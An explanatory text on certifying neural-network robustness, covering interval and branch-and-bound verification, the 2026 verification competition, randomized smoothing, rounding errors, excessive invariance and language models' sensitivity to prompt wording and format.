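A lower bound of −0.1 does not prove that the prediction stays the same, since it allows the margin to be negative somewhere. Both hidden units are positive throughout, so m = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) − 1.7 = 2x₁ − 1.7, and its true minimum is 2 × 0.9 − 1.7 = +0.1. The interval method's bound is 0.2 too low because it minimizes each hidden unit separately. The first is smallest when x₂ = 0.6 and the second when x₂ = 0.4, and no input has both values.

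The same steps work for a layer of any size. If the inputs to a layer Wx + b have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each weight replaced by its absolute value. The calculation takes little more computation than two ordinary runs of the network, but its errors grow from layer to layer.

Das and colleagues identify ReLU as the main source of this imprecision. If a unit's range lies entirely above or below zero, ReLU acts on it in a single known way. If the range extends to both sides of zero, the unit is "unstable", and the verifier must allow for both possibilities. Developers can reduce the problem by optimising the interval bound during training, which keeps the ranges narrow enough for a proof.

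### Complete verifiers

A tighter method tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. In the example, the verifier would carry the expressions x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ forward, add them to get 2x₁, and find the true minimum of +0.1. Unstable units need an extra step because ReLU has a kink at zero. The verifier encloses the curve between two straight lines, a technique called linear relaxation. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line joins the ends of the curve, and the lower line is αz, with any slope α from 0 to 1.

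A second toy network shows what this gains and what it still misses. It has one input z between −1 and 1, and its margin is

m = ReLU(z + 0.5) − ReLU(z) + 0.2.

The first term is never smaller than the second, so the true minimum is 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8. With linear relaxation, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(z + 0.5) is at least α(z + 0.5). The best slope is α = ½, which gives m ≥ −0.05. This bound is much closer to the true minimum, but it is still negative, so it does not prove that the prediction cannot flip.

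Splitting the problem into two cases by the sign of z gives a proof. If z is zero or more, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and the margin m is 0.7. If z is negative, the second term is zero and m is at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so the property holds for all z.

This strategy is called branch and bound. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole problem and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks a ReLU, splits the problem into the case where its input is negative and the case where it is not, and computes a new bound for each. It continues until every case has a positive bound or it finds an input that violates the property. The verifier can also split the input ranges. In the first example, cutting the range of x₂ into four equal slices raises the interval bound to 0.05 in each slice, which proves the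 property.

A complete verifier always returns either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time and its arithmetic is exact. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks because there are finitely many units to split. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a linear function on that branch, and linear programming can find its exact minimum.

The number of cases can double with each split. A network with 300 unstable units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs. Verifiers rarely have to check more than a tiny fraction of them, and much research aims to reduce the number checked or the work of checking them. Ren and colleagues observed that the lower bound usually rises with each split, so their method fixes several ReLUs at once. On 500 problems with small image classifiers, this cut the average running time by 17 to 30%.

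Exact verification is unlikely to become fast for every network, because a general verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses with three true-or-false variables each, and solving it means deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how to turn such a formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 when the formula is true, and a second becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output reach 1 while the second stays at or below zero. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows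 only polynomially with its size.

This is a worst-case statement. In the competition, four verifiers solved all 100 networks built this way, which had up to 100 variables.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result.

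The winner in July 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The problems also covered controllers, databases and sentence classifiers, so the overall rate says little about images. The winner's results on four image benchmarks varied widely:

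| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binary networks (traffic signs) | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size alone does not determine whether a proof is feasible. VGG-16, the largest network, has far more than the 10,000 hidden neurons that a 2023 review gave as the limit for one family of bounding methods. But its benchmark has only 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each, and some allow changes to just one pixel. The transformers were harder to verify despite having about 2,000 times fewer parameters, partly because their attention layers contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and partly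 because the benchmark's proposers had removed the images that a simple method could verify.

The traffic-sign networks show that ordinary accuracy is weak evidence of local robustness. Two of the three classified more than 95% of German test images correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Another benchmark covers camera movement, which the previous section discussed. The task is to prove or refute that moving the camera slightly leaves the predicted label of an indoor scene unchanged. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The specification gives each pixel a range that covers its values during the movement, and these ranges widen quickly as the camera moves further.

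The organisers do not know the right answer to most problems, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that their benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs independent confirmation. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden hard-to-find counterexamples.

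Researchers summarise many such proofs with certified accuracy, the share of held-out images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Ladner and colleagues report it for six networks trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a seven-layer convolutional network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255. A network trained for the larger radius of ε = 8/255 had an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5% at that radius.

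Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because some images without a certificate may still be robust. A wider version of the first network had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If all the unresolved images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%, so either network could be the more robust one. Across the six networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 images, which took about 35 days of computing.

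### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies predictions without tracing bounds through the layers. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, where g(x) is the class that f returns most often for copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The certificate applies to g, so the developer must deploy g rather than f.

Cohen and colleagues proved the standard guarantee in 2019. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy of x, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every image within Euclidean distance

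R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, every value in a CIFAR-10 image could change by about 5/255 and the image would stay within this radius.

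The guarantee holds because moving the image by a distance r moves the distribution of its noisy copies by r, and the old and new distributions overlap. This overlap limits how much the vote can change, whatever f does. One version of the proof shows that Φ⁻¹(p_A) can fall by at most r/σ and Φ⁻¹(p_B) rise by at most r/σ. In the example, the two values start at 2.33 and −2.33, so they cannot meet before r reaches 1.16.

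The proof holds for any f, regardless of its size. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter denoising model with a 305-million-parameter classifier. Together, the two models have about six times as many parameters as VGG-16.

#### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it from samples:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
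2. Classify a large new batch and count the votes for the candidate. A new batch is necessary because the first would overstate the support for the class it selected.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds 0.5, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The radius in the last step comes from the general formula with p_B = 1 − p_A, the highest probability the runner-up could have. Sun and colleagues use 10,000 copies and α = 0.001. If the candidate receives 5,100 of the 10,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.495, which is below 0.5, so the procedure abstains.

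The number of copies also caps the radius. If all 10,000 votes agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.9993, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for clean tests. For σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.6, the largest possible for any image. A million unanimous votes would raise the cap only to about 2.2 and would take a hundred times as much computation.

The guarantee is statistical. For each image, the chance that the sampling produces too large a bound is at most one in a thousand, so among 10,000 images, at most ten certificates are expected to overstate the radius. These errors come from the noise the procedure draws and do not depend on where the images come from.

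The procedure is slow because each certificate takes 10,000 runs of the network. Sun and colleagues measured 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images would take about 39 hours. A prediction without a radius takes about 100 runs in their setting.

#### Certified accuracy and the choice of noise

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify, so the noise level determines which radii have a useful certified accuracy. Sun and colleagues propose choosing the noise level σ separately for each image. A second smoothed network picks σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the procedure certifies a radius around the image within which this choice stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the class. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each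 gets half of α.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at five radii. The first three rows are for an existing classifier with fixed noise.

| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 4.89 |
| Chosen per image, after fine-tuning | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 6.65 |

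The zeros appear because the certified radius is capped at about 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. The new method certifies some images at every radius in the table. At radii from 0.5 to 1.0, it improved on an earlier per-image method by 16 to 20% in relative terms. However, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than the new method up to a radius of 1.25. Fixed noise also did better on ImageNet, with certified accuracies of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 60.6% and 48.0% for the new method. Choosing σ per image is useful mainly when one system must certify images at both small and large radii.

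To compare smoothing with complete verification, we have to convert between distances. On CIFAR-10, a change of 2/255 in every value has a Euclidean length of 0.43, so a smoothing certificate with radius 0.5 covers it. Smoothing certifies 57% of images at that radius, compared with 66% for the network that α,β-CROWN verified at ε = 2/255. A change of 8/255 in every value has a length of 1.74. The best certified accuracy that Sun and colleagues list for smoothing at radius 1.75 is below 9%, compared with 35.5% for complete verification. Smoothing therefore seems weak against changes that affect every pixel equally. It is better suited to changes measured by Euclidean distance and to networks too large for other verifiers.

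### Certified accuracy and individual certificates

A certified accuracy of 66% is an average over held-out images. With 10,000 test images, its sampling error is about one percentage point. Like any test-set result, the average applies only to images from the same source.

A certificate for an individual image requires no assumption about where the image came from. A user can run the verifier on a photograph outside the training set to check whether every image within ε of it receives the same label. If an attacker has already altered the photograph by no more than ε, a certificate of radius ε for the altered version proves that the original would have received the same label.

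Like any other invariance result, a certificate does not show that the predicted label is correct. The correct label for a new image is usually unknown, so the user cannot tell whether a certified prediction is right. A certificate also does not show that the label should stay the same, since a permitted change could turn the object into something else.

After a distribution shift, certificates for new images are as valid as before, but the method may certify fewer images. Certified accuracy may also fall, since it cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. For instance, one of the traffic-sign networks in the competition correctly classified 96.5% of German images, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, so its certified accuracy on the Chinese images could not be above 81.5%.

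These proofs usually do not cover natural distribution shift. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a robustness guarantee may depend on a model of possible attacks that natural distribution shift does not imply. For example, a certificate for a photograph taken on a sunny day does not cover a photograph of the same scene on a cloudy day, which needs its own certificate.

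### Rounding errors

The proofs above treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so a network that computes (100,000,000 + x) − 100,000,000 returns 0 instead of x for every x between 0 and 4. If x were the margin, a proof that it stays positive would be correct for real numbers, but the computer could still return a margin of 0.

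Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers can exploit floating-point error even when a verifier is sound or complete in theory. They took a network that a complete verifier had declared robust around certain images and used an efficient search to find inputs that violated the claim. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to produce wrong results.

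The error can also arise in the verifier's own calculation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example with only two weights. The network computes the scores t·x and −t·x, where t is a tiny positive number, so it chooses the first class for positive x and the second for negative x. The certifier under examination computes a safe radius by dividing the margin between the scores by a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. For positive x, the margin is 2t·x and the correct constant is 2t, so the safe radius is x, the distance to zero. Because of rounding, the certifier computed a constant of 0, which would mean that the margin never changes and the safe radius is unlimited, even though the label flips at zero.

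The paper's own certifier gives a small but safe constant of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹² for the same network. The certifier's developers formally verified the program. Jia and Rinard state that a verification system must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in the verifier. A conservative verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the true one. It must also allow for rounding when the network runs. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, say their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. They do not extend this claim to graphics processors.

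The competition's organisers have also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted inputs that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers ran the network in a fixed software environment. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the tool still received points, but the result did not count against a tool that had reported a proof. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

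Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed environment makes the results reproducible but does not resolve borderline cases. An input very close to the decision boundary may get one label in the competition's software and another on different hardware. A developer who relies on a proof therefore needs to know the largest rounding error on the deployed system and verify that the margin exceeds it.

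## Edits that should change the answer

A classifier that gives every input the same label passes every invariance test. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this as a limiting case. Low accuracy reveals such a classifier, but accuracy is less useful for detecting a model that handles ordinary inputs correctly and ignores a feature that matters only in unusual ones.

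Another of their examples is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel above half brightness white and all the others black. Small changes in brightness rarely cross the threshold, so most of them don't affect the classifier's answer. But a pen stroke at 49% brightness is turned black like the background before it reaches the network, even if that stroke changes a 1 into a 4.

### Excessive invariance

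A model is excessively invariant if it fails to respond to a change that alters the correct answer. If o(x) is the correct answer for an input x, the failure occurs when

f(x*) = f(x) although o(x*) ≠ o(x).

The adversarial examples in the previous section show the opposite failure, excessive sensitivity, where the prediction changes but the correct answer does not.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated excessive invariance with an image classifier that can run backwards. The classifier outputs class scores, which determine its prediction, and many other numbers that the prediction does not use. Together they contain enough information to reconstruct the image. The researchers combined the scores from one ImageNet photograph with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked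 like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 categories. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network. A search for similar images produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary 152-layer network.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the standard training objective, which does not encourage a network to use further features once a few are enough to predict the labels. To test this, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position revealed the class. An ordinary network made no errors on the training set but misclassified 73.8% of test digits, which lacked the extra pixel, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and largely ignore the digit. The reversible network misclassified 57.1%, which fell to 34.7% when the researchers changed the objective to penalise any information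 about the class in the numbers that the prediction does not use.

### Edits within a certified range

The reconstructed photographs looked nothing like the originals. But in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for excessive invariance within the limited range of changes that robustness certificates cover. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At ε = 0.4, a black pixel may rise to 0.4 and a white one may fall to 0.6, enough to draw a faint new stroke and fade an old one.

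For each digit, their program searched the training set for the image of a different digit that came closest to it after a small rotation or shift. It then moved the original's pixel values towards that image's as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of edited and untouched digits, and an edit succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

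| Largest change per pixel | Successful automatic edits | Successful edits by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An ordinary network matched the human labels on 33% of the successful edits at ε = 0.3, while a network trained to resist changes of that size matched them on none.

The team also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits of that size, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade edits, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would do about as well, since people saw a new digit in 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the handmade ones.

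The edits do not invalidate the proof, which shows that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within 0.4 of a certified image x. But a prediction counts as correct in the 87% figure if it matches the label of the original image, which assumes that o(x′) = o(x) throughout the range. This assumption is part of the specification, and the verifier did not check it. If the range around a certified 3 contains a picture of a 5, the proof guarantees that the network will classify the 5 as a 3.

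Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only clean, centred digits. For instance, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor guide to whether a shape is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even after changes of 0.4. A network can therefore use such a feature and do well on both accuracy and robustness.

A smaller ε would exclude some of the harmful edits, but no single value suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network that is robust at that distance must give the goldfinch and pineapple images the same label, but without that robustness the noise may change the label. A better distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of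 different classes. The researchers prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

Certificates for colour photographs usually cover much smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, whereas the certificates in the previous section covered 2/255 and 8/255. The digit experiment therefore does not show that those certificates include answer-changing edits, but it does show that a small ε is not a complete safeguard. Even networks trained to resist changes smaller than 0.1 were more likely than an ordinary network to miss the larger edits that altered the digit.

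### Graphs with provable answers

The digit experiments depend on people to decide the correct answer. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) chose a task whose correct answer a program can compute, which is finding a minimum spanning tree. For example, if towns have possible cable routes between them, each with a different cost, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of routes that connects all the towns. The model must label each route as in or out of the tree. A route is out exactly when it is the most expensive one on some loop.

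Suppose A–B costs 8, B–C costs 5 and A–C costs 9. These routes form a loop, so A–C is out and the other two are in. Dong and Qin apply three kinds of edit to such graphs:

- A bridge graft attaches a second graph by one new route. Let towns D and E have a route between them that costs 3, and connect them to the others by A–D, at a cost of 1. No loop can include A–D, because there is no other way back. The loops among the old towns stay the same, so every old route keeps its label.
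- A two-edge attachment uses two connecting routes. Adding B–E at a cost of 2 creates the loop A–D–E–B–A, whose most expensive route is A–B. That route must now leave the tree. Dong and Qin prove that if any old label changes, exactly one does, and they keep only the attachments for which a separate program confirms a change.
- A weight edit attaches nothing. If the cost of A–C falls from 9 to 7, A–B becomes the most expensive route on its loop, and the two routes swap labels.

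The main model was a graph transformer trained on graphs with 16 vertices (towns, in the example). Before any invariance training, its accuracy on 64-vertex graphs matched published results. But when Dong and Qin took the 64-vertex graphs it had solved perfectly and attached 64 more vertices by a bridge, the model changed at least one old label in 53 to 66% of them. Much of this was due to size, since the rate was below 0.5% when the original graph and the attachment had 16 vertices in total.

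They then trained the transformer to be invariant to bridge grafts. Some versions were trained on correctly labelled grafted graphs, some with a penalty for changing their predictions after a graft, and some with both. Others had a penalty for changing the internal features of the old edges. The table gives results for 16-vertex graphs with 16-vertex attachments, averaged over three training runs. A violation is a changed prediction on any old edge after a bridge graft. A response is a changed prediction on an edge whose correct label has changed. Accuracy is macro-F1 on unedited graphs, which weights the "in" and "out" labels equally and has a maximum of 1.

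| Training | Violations | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to weight edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 0.9984 |
| Grafted examples | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% | 0.9987 |
| Grafted examples and strong penalty | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 0.9985 |
| Strong penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% | 0.9981 |
| Strong penalty on internal features | 0.91% | 69.4% | 99.5% | 0.9982 |

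Invariance training reduced the violations and left accuracy almost unchanged, but it made the model miss many more of the attachments that change the answer. When the model missed one on a graph it had originally solved, it kept the one edge that the attachment should have removed from the tree.

A team that checked sensitivity only with weight edits would have seen no drawback to training with grafted examples and a strong penalty. Dong and Qin calculated how often a model both ignored the bridge graft and handled the weight edit correctly, among the graphs it had originally solved. This combined score rose from 97.0% to 98.9% with the training.

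A likely explanation is that every attachment in training was irrelevant, so the model could satisfy the objective by becoming less sensitive to attachments in general. Dong and Qin did not identify the mechanism. The two answer-changing edits also differ in other ways, such as the low cost of the connecting edges, so the experiment does not prove that the attachment itself made the difference. It does show that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion.

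The drawback was clearer on 64-vertex graphs, where accuracy also fell, from about 0.96 to between 0.76 and 0.94. A second kind of network, which passes messages only between neighbouring vertices, gained little from the training. With a weak penalty, its violations fell from 8.3% to 7.3%, but its response to two-edge attachments also fell, from 82.5% to 75.1%.

### Paired tests

An invariance test also needs a second set of edits, for which the output must change. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) calls the two sets "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". The violation rate is how often the output changes on the first set, and the response rate is how often it changes on the second. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores zero on both. Since a model can also respond with a new wrong answer, testers should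 report how often the new answer is correct. Dong and Qin add that the answer-changing edits should take the same form as the edits used in training. For a model trained on bridge grafts, this means attachments that alter the tree.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) built paired tests of this kind for language models in *Beyond Surface Forms*. They translate a logic problem into formulas, change an operator such as "or" to "and", and use a solver to check whether the final answer changes. A language model then rewrites the edited formula as a sentence. On one set of problems, two answer-preserving edits moved Gemma3-27B's accuracy only from 81.2% to 82.1%. This stability was misleading because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Testers therefore need to compare individual pairs of answers as well as the two averages.

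Language models can show excessive invariance without any training on irrelevant edits, probably because they have memorised familiar problems. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) took 25 well-known logic puzzles and made 149 altered versions with different solutions. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating the old solution. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) found a similar failure on 279 competition-style mathematics problems, where models applied a memorised method without checking whether it still fitted. In *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), telling a model to follow the literal wording helped only somewhat and generally lowered scores on the original problems. Newer models may do better on all these tests.

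Developers can also train on both kinds of edit. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) and tested it on the answer-changing edits that Tramèr's team had made by hand.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Adversarial examples | Answer-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
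| Adversarial examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds of edit together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Combined training recovered part of the lost sensitivity but reduced robustness somewhat. It also depended on correct labels for the edited digits, which ten people supplied. In a separate experiment, labels assigned by a program reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on unedited digits to 7.9%. Dong and Qin suggest training on answer-changing graphs as well, but they did not test this. Whether the sensitivity would carry over to new kinds of edit is unknown.

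### Carefully chosen transformations

A developer can try to avoid the problem by requiring invariance only under transformations that never change the answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, give a way to check this choice. Invariance under a half turn is correct for the digit 0, which keeps its label, incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9, and what they call extrinsic for a 4, which becomes a shape that does not occur in the data.

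An incorrect invariance sets a minimum error rate, because the model must give the same answer to all inputs that the transformations turn into one another. The error is smallest when the model gives the most common correct answer for those inputs, and it is then wrong on the rest. If two such inputs occur with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 and need different labels, the error rate is at least 0.3. A developer who knows the correct answers can calculate this minimum before training and use it to reject a transformation.

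The digit experiment supports choosing transformations carefully, because some of the permitted changes altered the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues also added small rotations and shifts, which preserve the digit, to the training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

In the graph study, a theorem guaranteed that every training edit preserved the answer, but the trained models still lost much of their response to other attachments. Choosing transformations that preserve the answer is therefore not enough if a network learns the invariance from examples, because those examples may not show where the invariance should stop.

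Building the invariance in avoided this loss. Dong and Qin split each graph into blocks, which are parts that stay connected when any single vertex is removed, and ran the network on each block separately. A bridge graft adds new blocks without altering the old ones, so the network's inputs and predictions for the old blocks stay the same. With the conventionally trained transformer, this removed every observed violation. The response to two-edge attachments went from 97.6% to 98.1%, and accuracy was essentially unchanged.

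The task itself therefore does not force a trade-off between invariance and sensitivity. But splitting the graph could not undo most of the damage from invariance training. For the model trained on grafted examples with a strong penalty, splitting raised the response only from 68.9% to 73.4%. The method also requires a task that divides into parts that need to share little or nothing. Spanning trees and shortest paths do, but there is no comparable rule for dividing a photograph or a written question.

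## The same question put to a language model in different ways

A language model should give the same answer to a question if the user paraphrases it, makes a typo or reorders the answer options. Rewording follows no formula, so developers cannot average over all paraphrases of a question as they can over the four quarter turns of an image. Most of the evidence on invariance to wording therefore comes from tests.

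### Tests of sentiment classifiers

By 2019, researchers had tested how language-processing models respond to typing errors, changed names and rewordings chosen to fool them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combined such tests in a general method called CheckList. Its invariance tests apply metamorphic testing to edits that should not change a text's label. CheckList also tests models on simple sentences with known labels and includes directional tests, in which an edit may change the output in only one direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

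In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon on tweets addressed to airlines. They counted a pair of predictions as a failure if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so label changes caused by a near tie did not count. The table gives the failure rates.

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace neutral words with other neutral words | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
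| Add random links or user names | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |

Names can also signal a person's sex or ethnicity, a case that the next section covers.

Microsoft's service had the lowest failure rate for every edit, but it misjudged every test sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A classifier can be fairly stable under irrelevant edits and still miss a negation that reverses the meaning. Microsoft's team had already tested the service extensively, but then spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs it had not known about.

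### Prompt format

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varies only the layout of prompts to large language models. It uses a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats by varying the capitals, spaces, punctuation and list numbering. For instance, "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". The words stay the same, so it is reasonable to assume that the meaning does too.

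For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats p₁, …, p₁₀ and measured the accuracy A under each. They define the spread as

spread = max A(pⱼ) − min A(pⱼ).

The median spread in accuracy between prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points across several models, including Meta's LLaMA-2. In one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats per task, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

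Sclar and colleagues found no format that suited every model, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. They compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. When one version led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time. Accuracy also changed erratically from format to format. When the team altered a format in two small steps, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the three accuracies were in random order. A tester therefore cannot assume that an untested format will score between two similar ones.

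These models are now several generations old, and their figures are best read as history.

### Order of the answer options

A multiple-choice question with four options can list them in 24 orders. If the correct option moves from A to C, the model's answer should change from A to C while the text it chooses stays the same. The text should be invariant and the letter equivariant, so a tester who compares only letters will count correct behaviour as a failure.

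A model that always answers "A" to four-option questions scores 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, 100% if they are all in position A, and 0% if they are all in position B. Rotating the options so that each appears once in every position separates a preference for a position from knowledge of the answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a simpler order test on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had to decide whether two questions were duplicates. Swapping the questions changed 4.4% of BERT's predictions and 2.2% of RoBERTa's. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that labeling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

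### Names and numbers in a sum

Changing the numbers in a sum changes its answer, so the test is whether the model still answers correctly. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K into templates, with variables for the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem, keeping the numbers close to the original range, to make 50 test sets of 100 problems.

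The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. These gaps show that the models solved some versions of a problem and failed others, since a model that treated all versions alike would score the same on every set. They do not show that some sets were harder than others, because chance alone could produce them. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score would be √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically lie about 18 points apart.

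Scores varied less when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names than when they changed the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the distribution of scores on the new versions. One possible reason is that the original problems had leaked into the training data.

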